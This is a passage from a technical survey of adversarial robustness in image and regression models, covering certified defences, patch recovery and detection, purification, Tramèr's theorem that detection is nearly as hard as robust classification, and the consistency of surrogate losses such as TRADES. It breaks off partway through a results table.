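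The proxy does worse at larger limits because the correction becomes severe. At a limit of 0.75, the permitted share on clean inputs is less than one in a thousand. A defender would need about 1,200 calibration inputs to establish that, but the experiments used between 200 and 500. Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images directly, and the average false-approval rate stayed below 2%.

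The proxy gives up the guarantee for each input to achieve this saving. A smoothing certificate holds for an individual picture, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas the proxy's guarantee covers the average over many pictures and can be poor for some kinds. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.12, the full certificate rejected about 6% of the pictures that the proxy approved. The figure was 4% for ships and 12% for cats and deer. Pictures that only just passed the threshold were also much riskier than those with the highest scores.

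The average is also taken over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration pictures, the error rate on clean pictures averaged 2.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across calibration sets. A defender has only one calibration set, so their error rate may be higher than the average. If the clean inputs change over time, the defender has to recalibrate.

A deliberate attacker makes this worse. The guarantee assumes the clean inputs come from the usual distribution and the attacker can only perturb them. A malware author who finds one file that often gets through can send it ten thousand times. The false-approval rate for ordinary files would still be below 5%, but that would not protect the recipients. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

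### Patches: recovery and detection

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a stop sign can change a small part of the picture as much as they like. No useful distance limit describes this attack, but another patch in the same place can undo it, because the original $x$ and the received $x'$ differ only inside one small rectangle. A defender can therefore certify the received picture against every possible patch, including the one that restores the original.

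*PatchCleanser* (2021) bounds the gap by masking parts of the image. It applies one mask at a time from a set chosen so that at least one mask completely hides any patch. If all the predictions agree, it returns their label. Otherwise, it adds a second mask to each version whose prediction differs from the majority. If a version's first mask already hides the patch, its label should stay the same wherever the second mask goes. PatchCleanser therefore returns a label that stays the same under every second mask, or the majority label if there is none. When every pair of masks gives the same label, no single patch can change the output.

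Yatsura and colleagues extend the idea to segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. They divide the picture into columns as wide as the patch and make five versions, each showing every fifth column. A second network fills in the hidden parts, the segmentation model labels the completed pictures, and each pixel takes the majority label. A patch can touch at most two columns, so it can affect at most two of the five versions. If all five versions of the received picture give a pixel the same label, at least three versions of the clean picture would also give it that label, so the pixel's prediction gap is zero.

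This is certified recovery. Certified detection, which is weaker, keeps the model's ordinary output and raises an alarm if masking parts of the picture changes that output. It guarantees that a patch cannot both change a label and avoid the alarm, provided that the clean picture would not have raised an alarm. The defender cannot check this condition without the clean picture, so, as Yatsura and colleagues point out, detection gives no guarantee for a received picture, even when it raises no alarm.

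After an alarm, detection also does not show the defender which label is correct. Combining detection with label recovery is awkward. *CrossCert* (2024) explains that when a patch makes PatchCleanser's masked predictions disagree, so that PatchCleanser has to recover the label, a detector based on the same masks always raises an alarm, even if the recovered label is correct.

Recovery loses much more accuracy than detection. On ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, detection certified and correctly labelled 63.6% of pixels against patches covering 1% of the picture. Recovery did so for 46.2% of pixels, against patches half that size. It also reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 53% to 25%, while detection left the output unchanged. To estimate how many pixels a defender could certify after an attack, Yatsura and colleagues tested recovery against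 two patches at once, the equivalent of doubling a distance limit. For patches covering 0.1% of the picture, they could certify and correctly label 42% of pixels.

### Numerical predictions

Smoothing a model that predicts a number usually means averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies this to models that forecast movement. There is no class label to keep unchanged, so the defender needs a bound on how much an attack can change the average.

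Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive one from the variance $C$ of the predictions on the noisy copies. If $g$ is the smoothed model, then for any clean input within $r$ of $x'$,

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \;\leq\; \sqrt{C\,\big(e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1\big)}.$$

The bound comes from reweighting each noisy copy by how much more likely it is under the clean cloud than under the received one, which turns an average over the received cloud into one over the clean cloud. This changes the average by at most the standard deviation of the predictions times that of the weights, and the variance of the weights is $e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1$.

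Suppose a model estimates a person's age from a photograph, the noise level is 0.5, and the estimates on noisy copies have a standard deviation of 4 years. The clean estimate is then within 1.1 years of the received one at a distance limit of 0.14, and within 5.2 years at a limit of 0.50.

Zhang and Frank tighten the bound by also measuring $G$, the slope of the smoothed model at the received input:

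$$|g(x) - g(x')| \;\leq\; r\,G + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2 G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - r^2/\sigma^2}$$

The variance alone doesn't rule out predictions that rise steeply in the attacker's direction, but measuring the slope does. If the slope is 2 years per unit of distance, the bound at a distance of 0.14 falls from 1.1 years to 0.5. At 0.50 it falls only from 5.2 to 4.3, because the slope at one point gives little information about predictions further away.

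In a test on 100 photographs of faces, Zhang and Frank looked for the largest distance at which they could certify that the estimated age would change by no more than 6 years. This distance averaged 2.15 when they used the mean, variance, slope and known range of ages, compared with 0.82 for an earlier method that returned zero for 59 of the photographs. The certificates rely on estimates of the variance and slope that are reliable only for large samples. When Zhang and Frank attacked a model that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, the attack succeeded within the certified distance for 2 of 100 digits.

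The median of the noisy predictions can also replace the average. *FS-IQA* (2025) reviews earlier work that applied this approach to image-quality models. With the median, the bound for class probabilities applies directly, because "the prediction is below 40" is an event with a probability. With noise of 0.5 and a limit of 0.14, the clean median lies between the 39th and 61st percentiles of the predictions on noisy copies of $x'$. A few extreme predictions barely affect these percentiles, although they could greatly increase the variance.

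### Prediction sets

When one label is uncertain, a defender can return several instead of abstaining, using conformal prediction to decide how many. The defender gives every possible label a score, such as its smoothed probability, and uses labelled calibration examples to find a threshold that the true label's score exceeds 90% of the time. For a new input, the model returns every label whose score exceeds the threshold. On average, 90% of these sets contain the true label, but only if the new inputs resemble the calibration examples. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts how researchers found that adversarial perturbations break this guarantee and then used smoothing to restore it.

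The repair is to give each label the highest score it could have had anywhere in the inverse set. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and the scores on the received picture are 0.80 for cat, 0.13 for dog, 0.05 for fox and 0.02 for wolf. With noise of 0.5, the set changes with the distance limit:

| Distance limit | Highest score for dog, fox and wolf | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.13, 0.05, 0.02 | Cat |
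| 0.14 | 0.20, 0.09, 0.04 | Cat, dog |
| 0.50 | 0.45, 0.26, 0.146 | Cat, dog, fox |

Every label in the clean input's ordinary set is also in the enlarged set, because its score cannot have been higher than the bound. An attacker can therefore add labels but cannot remove any of these. This guarantee holds for each input, while the 90% chance of including the true label is still an average.

The developer can instead make the correction in advance, during calibration. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that this reverses the direction of the bound, which now runs from clean inputs to perturbed ones. Because the calibration examples are clean, the developer replaces each one's score with the lowest score in its allowed set, not its inverse set, and derives a more lenient threshold from these lower scores. The true label on a perturbed input then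 scores at least as high as the bound for its clean version.

Both methods normally need many noisy runs to estimate each score. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces this to one run by applying the smoothing bound to the failure rate of the whole procedure. To guarantee 90% coverage at a limit of 0.14 with noise of 0.5, the developer calibrates on noisy examples for 94.1% coverage, because an attacker can raise the resulting 5.9% failure rate to at most 10%. Unlike the proxy certificate, all these methods need labelled calibration data, because their guarantee covers the true label, not just the clean prediction.

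### If the attacker exceeds the limit

Everything above assumes that the clean input is in the inverse set. But an attacker can exceed the defender's limit and push an image so far into the wrong class that the wrong prediction is certified. Cullen and colleagues warn that words like "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions.

This is a serious problem for images. Cullen and colleagues also show how to convert a certificate from one measure of distance to another. After conversion, a Euclidean radius of 0.42 on a picture with 150,528 colour values covers changes of only 0.28/255 to every value. An attacker who may change every value by 8/255, the usual limit for smaller pictures, can move the image about 29 times as far as the certificate reaches. Rotating the picture can also move it far outside the certified radius without making it look suspicious.

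Despite this objection, the bound is still useful. A defender can report the certified radius instead of a yes or no, without assuming a limit on the size of the attack. In the worked example, either the attacker moved the image by more than 0.42, or the label is the one the clean image would have had. The defender then needs only an estimate of how likely an attack beyond that radius is. For a certified input, the probability that the attacker changed the label is at most the probability that the attacker exceeded the radius, plus a small allowance for sampling error. With the costs used for the mail server earlier, delivering a certified file is the best choice if this sum is below 2%.

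Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial protection can improve security, but doubt that users will understand its limits. They also point out that attackers can use certified radii to work out where no perturbation will succeed and search elsewhere. They recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

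## Estimating the gap with a stand-in for the clean input

A defender can estimate the gap, rather than prove a bound on it, by trying to undo the attack. The defender makes a stand-in $s$ from the received input $x'$, for example by smoothing or compressing an image, adding a little random noise, or reconstructing it with a generative model. The defender then runs $f$ on both versions and uses $\ell(f(s), f(x'))$ to estimate the prediction gap $\ell(f(x), f(x'))$. This doesn't require a limit on what the attacker can change. It works if the transformation removes the effect of the attack and keeps the details that $f$ needs to classify the clean input.

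### How wrong the estimate can be

If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

$$\ell(f(x), f(x')) \leq \ell(f(x), f(s)) + \ell(f(s), f(x')),$$
$$\ell(f(s), f(x')) \leq \ell(f(x), f(s)) + \ell(f(x), f(x')).$$

By the upper line, the true gap exceeds the estimate by at most $\ell(f(x), f(s))$. By the lower line, the estimate exceeds the true gap by at most the same amount. Therefore

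$$\big|\,\text{true gap} - \text{estimated gap}\,\big| \;\leq\; \ell(f(x), f(s)).$$

The right side is the gap between the model's predictions on the clean input and on the stand-in. The stand-in can look different from the clean input, as long as the model gives both nearly the same prediction.

The table gives four invented examples, each with two classes. The three columns after the description give the probability of class 1, and total variation measures the gaps.

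| Received picture | Clean | Received | Stand-in | True gap | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, and the transformation undoes it | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Attacked with almost no effect | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Not attacked, but hard to classify | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attacked, and the attack survives | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

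A defender can transform clean inputs in advance to measure errors like the one for the unattacked picture. The true gap for a clean input is zero, so the whole estimate is error. The error for the attack that survives the transformation is much harder to predict, because it depends on what the attacker does.

The bound holds for the 0-1 loss, total variation and the absolute difference between two numbers. For squared error and Jensen-Shannon divergence, it holds after taking square roots. It can fail for KL divergence. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.90, 0.10), the perturbed one is (0.9999, 0.0001), as in case C of the comparison of class losses, and the stand-in's is (0.99, 0.01). The KL divergence from the clean prediction to the stand-in's is only 0.144, but the true gap is 0.596 and the estimate is 0.036, an error of 0.560. If the attacker pushes the perturbed probability of class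 2 closer to zero, this error grows without limit, while the divergence from the clean prediction to the stand-in's stays at 0.144.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) is the simplest version of this idea and is now mainly of historical interest. Inputs are often more detailed than a model needs, which gives attackers more to work with. The defender therefore removes some of the detail, either by storing colours with fewer bits or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the model's class probabilities before and after this step, which gives twice the total variation distance, and raises an alarm if the sum is above a threshold.

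With 3 bits per colour value instead of 8, only eight levels remain. Every value from 92 to 127 becomes 109, so most small changes disappear. But 128 becomes 146, so rounding enlarges the few changes that cross a boundary between levels.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that in early tests, a detector that combined both transformations was right on 99.74% of a test set in which half the pictures were attacked. It also reports that squeezing alone restored the correct label on 84% to 100% of the attacked pictures. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection accuracies of 98.80% for handwritten digits and 87.50% for CIFAR-10 against a stronger family of attacks.

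None of these attacks took the detector into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* also tested an attacker who knew about the squeezing. This attacker found pictures that the model still misclassified after squeezing, and squeezing changed the model's probabilities so little that the detector raised no alarm. As in the last row of the table, the stand-in is as wrong as the received input, and the estimated gap is close to zero.

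### Purification

A defender can also act directly on the stand-in's prediction, which researchers call purification. The remaining loss compared with the clean prediction is $\ell(f(x), f(s))$, the same quantity that limits the error of the estimate. Tests of purification therefore measure how good the stand-ins are.

Diffusion-based purification uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. The defender adds enough noise to the received picture to drown out the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise. Some of the attack remains if the defender adds too little noise, but adding too much erases details of the original, and the reconstruction may show something else.

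Croce and colleagues tested defences that run an optimisation on each input, including seven purification defences. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, for the purification defences by Yoon, Qian, Hwang, Alfarra and their colleagues. Yoon's is the closest to diffusion-based purification because it also reconstructs the picture with a generative model.

| Defence | Network alone | Originally reported | Measured by Croce and colleagues |
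|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon | 0.0% | 69.7% | 33.7% |
| Qian | 7.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% |
| Hwang | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| Alfarra | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Purifying the attacked pictures with Yoon's defence cut the network's error rate from 100% to about two thirds, but each prediction took 176 times as long. For the two networks that already resisted attacks fairly well, purification made no difference or reduced accuracy.

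Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* that diffusion-based purification also proved much less robust when later evaluators attacked it with better gradients. But one reconstruction method, a compression defence in *Keep It Real* (discussed earlier), withstood all the attacks in that study.

### Perturbation consistency

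Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six stand-ins for each picture by separately rotating it 2°, making it 10% brighter, raising its contrast by 10%, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly and compressing it as a JPEG. Their consistency score averages two numbers: the share of the six versions that keep the original label, and 1 minus the average change in the highest class probability.

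They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a ten-step gradient search that ignored the consistency test. To measure how well a score separated clean pictures from attacked ones, they used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean picture scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Below 0.5, attacked pictures tend to score higher than clean ones.

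| Attack limit | Consistency score | Model's confidence | Stability of internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 8/255 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Confidence is misleading here because the attack makes the network assign very high confidence to the wrong class. Consistency works better, but its AUROC falls as the attacks get larger, probably because larger attacks push pictures further into the wrong class, where mild transformations no longer restore the original label. The right-hand column measures how much the six transformations change the network's internal representation of the picture, and it was the best detector at all three limits.

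Kalita and Singh then attacked four of the networks with a method that took the consistency test into account, varying how much weight it gave to passing the test.

| Attack limit | Weight on passing the test | Predictions changed | AUROC of consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | None | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | Some | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | Heavy | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | None | 100% | 0.76 |
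| 8/255 | Some | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | Heavy | 9% | 0.05 |

When the attack put heavy weight on passing the test, the attacked pictures were more stable than the clean ones, but very few predictions changed. An intermediate weight is more worrying for a defender, because most predictions still changed and the test scored only modestly better than guessing. Kalita and Singh tried only one informed attack and do not claim the test is robust against stronger ones.

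The transformations also cause errors on clean pictures. In a group of ImageNet networks adapted to CIFAR-10, JPEG compression alone changed 21.7% of the labels, while the change in brightness affected 2.8%. A defender who raised an alarm whenever compression changed a label would raise a false alarm on about one in five clean pictures.

Kalita and Singh also tested whether consistency can reveal ordinary mistakes on clean pictures. For the adapted networks, it separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.82 across four collections of pictures, compared with 0.88 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Whether a small transformation changes a label depends mostly on how close the top two classes already were, which the confidence reflects too. Consistency adds information mainly when something, such as an attack, has distorted the confidence.

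The standard score compares the highest probabilities even when they belong to different classes, so it counts a switch from 90% "cat" to 90% "dog" as no change in confidence. Using total variation as the loss instead raised the AUROC for mistakes on clean pictures slightly, from 0.819 to 0.828.

### Recent correction and detection methods

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, defend CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it with text descriptions. They edit one layer of the network so that the internal shift typical of an attack produces a strong signal. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the defence changes each colour value by up to 4/255 to move the picture's internal representation away from its current position and towards the region typical of clean pictures. The model then classifies the changed picture as a stand-in for the clean one.

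Across 16 datasets, this raised average accuracy under attack from 1.0% to 52.3% at a limit of 1/255, and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. When Wang and colleagues tested an informed attacker on ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, still far above the undefended model's 0.3% under the same attack. The informed attack used only ten steps and a very small limit, so a more persistent attacker could probably lower accuracy further. At 4/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 35.3% on pictures of general objects and 8.2% on scenes.

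Attacked pictures often get confident but wrong predictions, so Ma and colleagues first change the picture to make the model less certain, then change it again to make the model more certain, hoping the prediction settles on the original class. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) attacks the received picture again until its label changes, and returns the new label. An attack that uses the smallest possible perturbation leaves the picture just across a decision boundary, so a small push often returns it to its original class. The original label is harder to recover when the attack has moved the picture further or targeted an unlikely class.

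The main claims of both papers concern a wide range of existing attacks, not an attacker who has studied the correction. The method of Morimoto and colleagues also depends on a separate detector, because it always returns a different label from the one it receives. Its estimate of the gap under the 0-1 loss is therefore 1 even for a clean picture.

The detector of Li and Shoukry, described earlier, needs no stand-in because it compares two ways of classifying the same internal features. Its theorem also covers informed attackers, but only if the perturbation is limited and the classes are far enough apart. On CLIP, the detector caught 94% of attacks, but 29% of its alarms were false. If half the test pictures were attacked, it would have raised false alarms on about 38% of the clean ones.

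### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Detection sounds easier than correct classification, since the defender only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that it is not much easier. Suppose a detector labels a clean input $x$ correctly and, for every perturbed input within a distance $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. It can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks of up to $\epsilon/2$:

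1. Run the detector on the received input $x'$. If there is no alarm, return its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that raises no alarm.
3. Return the detector's label for that input.

The search always succeeds, because the clean input $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and raises no alarm. Any input it finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$, so it is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Within that distance, the detector either raises an alarm or gives the correct label. The input it found raised no alarm, so its label is correct.

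The input the search finds is a perfect stand-in under the 0-1 loss. The proof also works if the clean prediction replaces the true label. Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three but correct only one.

For a deep network, the search would take far too long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computation. So a claim to have built a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier, even a very slow one, deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have built the classifier itself.

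Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, including feature squeezing and methods by Roth, Miller, Lee and their colleagues. Roth's method tests how predictions respond to added noise. In the table, a detector succeeds on a picture if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version and either correctly labels or rejects every attacked version.

| Detector | Data | Attack limit | Success rate implied by the paper | Best robust classifier at half the limit |
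|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Euclidean, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much better than the best at the time, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors. Some of the claims are still implausible. Lee's result implies 81% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 10/255, while the best CIFAR-10 classifier discussed earlier reaches 75% at the easier limit of 8/255. A detector that passes this check, as Roth's does, may still fail against a better attack.

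Results for certified defences closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that withstands attacks of up to $\epsilon/2$, the defender can raise an alarm whenever some input within $\epsilon/2$ of the received one has a different label. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ to $x'$ and there is no alarm, the point halfway between them must have the same label as both, so the prediction has not changed. The drawback is that every clean input near a decision boundary also raises an alarm.

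*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) shows how quickly false alarms can increase with the protected distance. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, its detector caught 99.0% of attacks at a distance of 0.05, with false alarms on 4.0% of clean pictures. At a distance of 0.5, it caught 99.6% of attacks, with false alarms on 32.2% of clean pictures. Without the robust training, the false-alarm rate at 0.5 was 93.6%.

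Tramèr's proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to printed patches, which researchers usually measure by the number of adjacent pixels they cover. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, limit the computing resources of the attacker and defender instead of the distance. They prove that for classification, detecting attacks is equivalent to answering correctly despite them. For tasks with many valid answers, they construct an example where, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender can answer correctly but provably cannot detect the attack.

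### Altered, changed, and by how much

An alarm may mean that someone altered the input, that the alteration changed the prediction, or that it changed the prediction by a particular amount. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

In Kalita and Singh's informed attack at 4/255, with heavy weight on passing the test, the attacker altered every picture but changed only 6% of the predictions. The consistency score failed as a test for alteration, with an AUROC of 0.09. But on the same attacked pictures, it separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, while confidence did no better than guessing. A defender who only wants to know whether to act on the label can ignore alterations that had no effect, but catching attackers requires a test for alteration.

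Knowing that a prediction changed may still not be enough to decide what to do. Morimoto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects an altered road sign. If the car ignores the sign, it may run a stop sign, but if it stops at every altered sign, it may stop in traffic at a speed limit sign. Knowing that the label changed is enough to recover the original when there are only two classes, but with ten classes, nine candidates remain.

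The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every estimated gap would not change it. The size of the gaps therefore needs a separate test. An evaluator who has both the clean and perturbed inputs can calculate the true and estimated gaps for each pair and report the difference, including under an informed attack. For the four invented pictures at the start of this section, the estimates are off by 0.31 on average and by 0.83 at worst.

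## How the loss decides what training achieves and whether accuracy must suffer

Bounding or estimating the gap does not change the model, but training can shrink the gap. Developers cannot minimise the robust error directly, because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. They minimise a surrogate loss instead, and the choice of surrogate affects both the model's robustness and its accuracy on clean inputs.

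### Consistency

Suppose a model gives each input a single score $f(x)$ and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ otherwise. A surrogate loss $\phi$ is a function of $\alpha = y f(x)$, the product of the true label $y$ and the score, which is positive when the prediction is right. Common choices are the hinge loss, $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$, and the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Both are convex, meaning a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it.

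A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every sequence of models whose average surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the error also approaches its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, so the hinge and logistic losses are both consistent.

Under attack, the developer minimises the worst surrogate loss in each allowed set and hopes that the robust error will fall with it. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved that no convex loss guarantees this for every distribution of data. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) then found the exact condition in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. For losses that are continuous, never increase and approach zero for large scores, a loss is consistent under attack if and only if

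$$\inf_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class, and the right side is the loss from a score of zero. A loss therefore passes if choosing either label gives a lower average loss on such an input than a score of zero does. A convex loss cannot pass, because the average of its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero, their midpoint.

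| Loss | Lowest average on a tie | Loss at zero | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.5 | 0.731 | Yes |
| Margin loss, $\min(1, \max(1-\alpha, 0))$ | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

The ordinary sigmoid is not convex and still fails, so giving up convexity is not enough. The margin loss has the practical drawback of being flat for all negative products, so an example that the model gets wrong contributes nothing to a gradient step.

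### The counterexample

The proof that convex losses fail uses a very simple problem. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, whose radius is the attacker's perturbation limit. The two labels are equally likely at every point, so no model can have an error below 50%, and a model that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% even under attack.

Suppose a model's score is $+1/n$ everywhere except at the exact centre of the ball, where it is $-1/n$. An attacker can move any other input to the centre, and can move the centre to other points, so it can always give the score the wrong sign. The robust error is therefore 100% for every $n$. The worst-case surrogate loss is $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows. For a convex loss, $\phi(0)$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any model can reach.

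| Model | Worst-case logistic loss | Largest change in probability | Robust error | Worst-case margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 10$ | 0.744 | 0.05 | 100% | 1 |
| $n = 100$ | 0.698 | 0.005 | 100% | 1 |
| $n = 1000$ | 0.694 | 0.0005 | 100% | 1 |
| Best possible | 0.693 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

The margin loss stays at twice its minimum, which reveals the problem. A developer who watched only the logistic loss would think training had almost finished. The prediction gap in total variation (third column) shrinks to zero, while the gap under the 0-1 loss stays at 1.

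Without an attacker, indecision does no harm on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class, since either answer is wrong half the time. Under attack, indecision is the worst option, because scores close to zero on both sides let the attacker choose the answer. Losses that satisfy the condition prevent this by keeping the best scores at least some fixed distance from zero.

Published claims about this part of the theory have contradicted each other. Researchers often check whether a loss is calibrated, a property tested one input at a time. Without an attack, calibration is equivalent to consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that this equivalence fails under attack, where the loss at one input depends on the scores around it, and that an earlier published proof was therefore wrong. They also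 concluded that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the data. This does not contradict the "yes" rows in the first table, because they count a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels and study restricted families of models, such as linear ones. Meunier and colleagues warn that small changes in definitions like these can make results meaningless.

### When a convex loss still works

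A problem where the label is a coin toss everywhere is unusual, and the failure of convex losses on it doesn't determine how they do on other data. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that if the data distribution is smooth enough to have a density, a typical convex loss is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique. Unique here means that if two such classifiers disagree in some region, every other way of labeling that region must be equally good. The coin-toss problem violates this condition because "always $+1$" and "always $-1$" are both optimal, but most mixtures of the two are much worse.

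For two bell curves with the same spread and means of 0 and 2, convex losses are consistent if the attacker's limit is below 1, half the distance between the means, but not at larger limits. For two bell curves with the same mean and different spreads, they are consistent at every limit. They are also consistent if the two classes are more than twice the attacker's limit apart, which is roughly what people assume about most image collections. Frank also cites a distribution where uniqueness fails at every limit and says the general conditions for uniqueness are an open problem.

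Consistency is a guarantee about the limit, which training never reaches. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds how fast the robust error falls. For losses that meet the condition above, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. For convex losses, the bound depends on the distribution of the data. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives bounds for a particular family of models, which is closer to a developer's situation.

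The surrogate only partly explains why trained networks fall short. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) calculated the lowest worst-case cross-entropy that any classifier could achieve on a given set of examples. They connected two examples from different classes if the attacker could turn both into the same input, as in the game that Feige and colleagues solved for the mail server. The probabilities a model gives to the correct labels of a connected pair can then add up to at most 1. For a single pair of equally common examples, a model achieves the lowest cross-entropy by giving each correct label a probability of one half, the same undecided state as in the counterexample.

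Networks trained with standard robust methods came fairly close to the lowest possible cross-entropy on the training data, but stayed much further from the lowest possible 0-1 error. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that using cross-entropy as a surrogate for 0-1 error causes some of the excess error, but not all of it, since the networks didn't reach the lowest possible cross-entropy either.

### Training on the gap itself

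Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss between the perturbed prediction and the true label. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, instead adds a weighted prediction gap to the clean loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\text{cross-entropy}\big(f(x), y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The two terms correspond to the clean error and to the part of the robust error that the attacker causes. The weight $\beta$ sets their relative importance, and its usual value for CIFAR-10 is 6, according to *SORA* (2026). The second term uses no label, so the developer can also compute it on unlabelled inputs.

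Zhang and colleagues derive the method from a theorem about two-class models. If $\phi$ is the hinge loss, it states that

$$\text{robust error} - \text{lowest possible clean error} \;\leq\; \text{excess clean loss} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in B(x)} \phi\big(\beta f(x) f(x')\big).$$

The product $f(x)f(x')$ is negative when the attack changes the predicted label, and a small positive product still gives a nonzero loss. The bound was within 0.007 of the true value in a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, an easy problem on which the models were right more than 99% of the time under attack.

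For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace the last term with a multi-class loss between the two predictions, in practice KL divergence, and call this step a heuristic. In the counterexample, with $\beta = 1$ and the hinge loss, the model with scores of $\pm 1/n$ has a total loss of about 2 and a constant score of 1 has a total loss of 1, so training would lead away from the bad model. With KL divergence instead, the bad model's clean loss approaches its minimum of 0.693 and its gap approaches zero. The version of TRADES that people use therefore has the same weakness as ordinary adversarial training.

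A higher weight shrinks the gap but causes more mistakes on clean inputs. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8 points |
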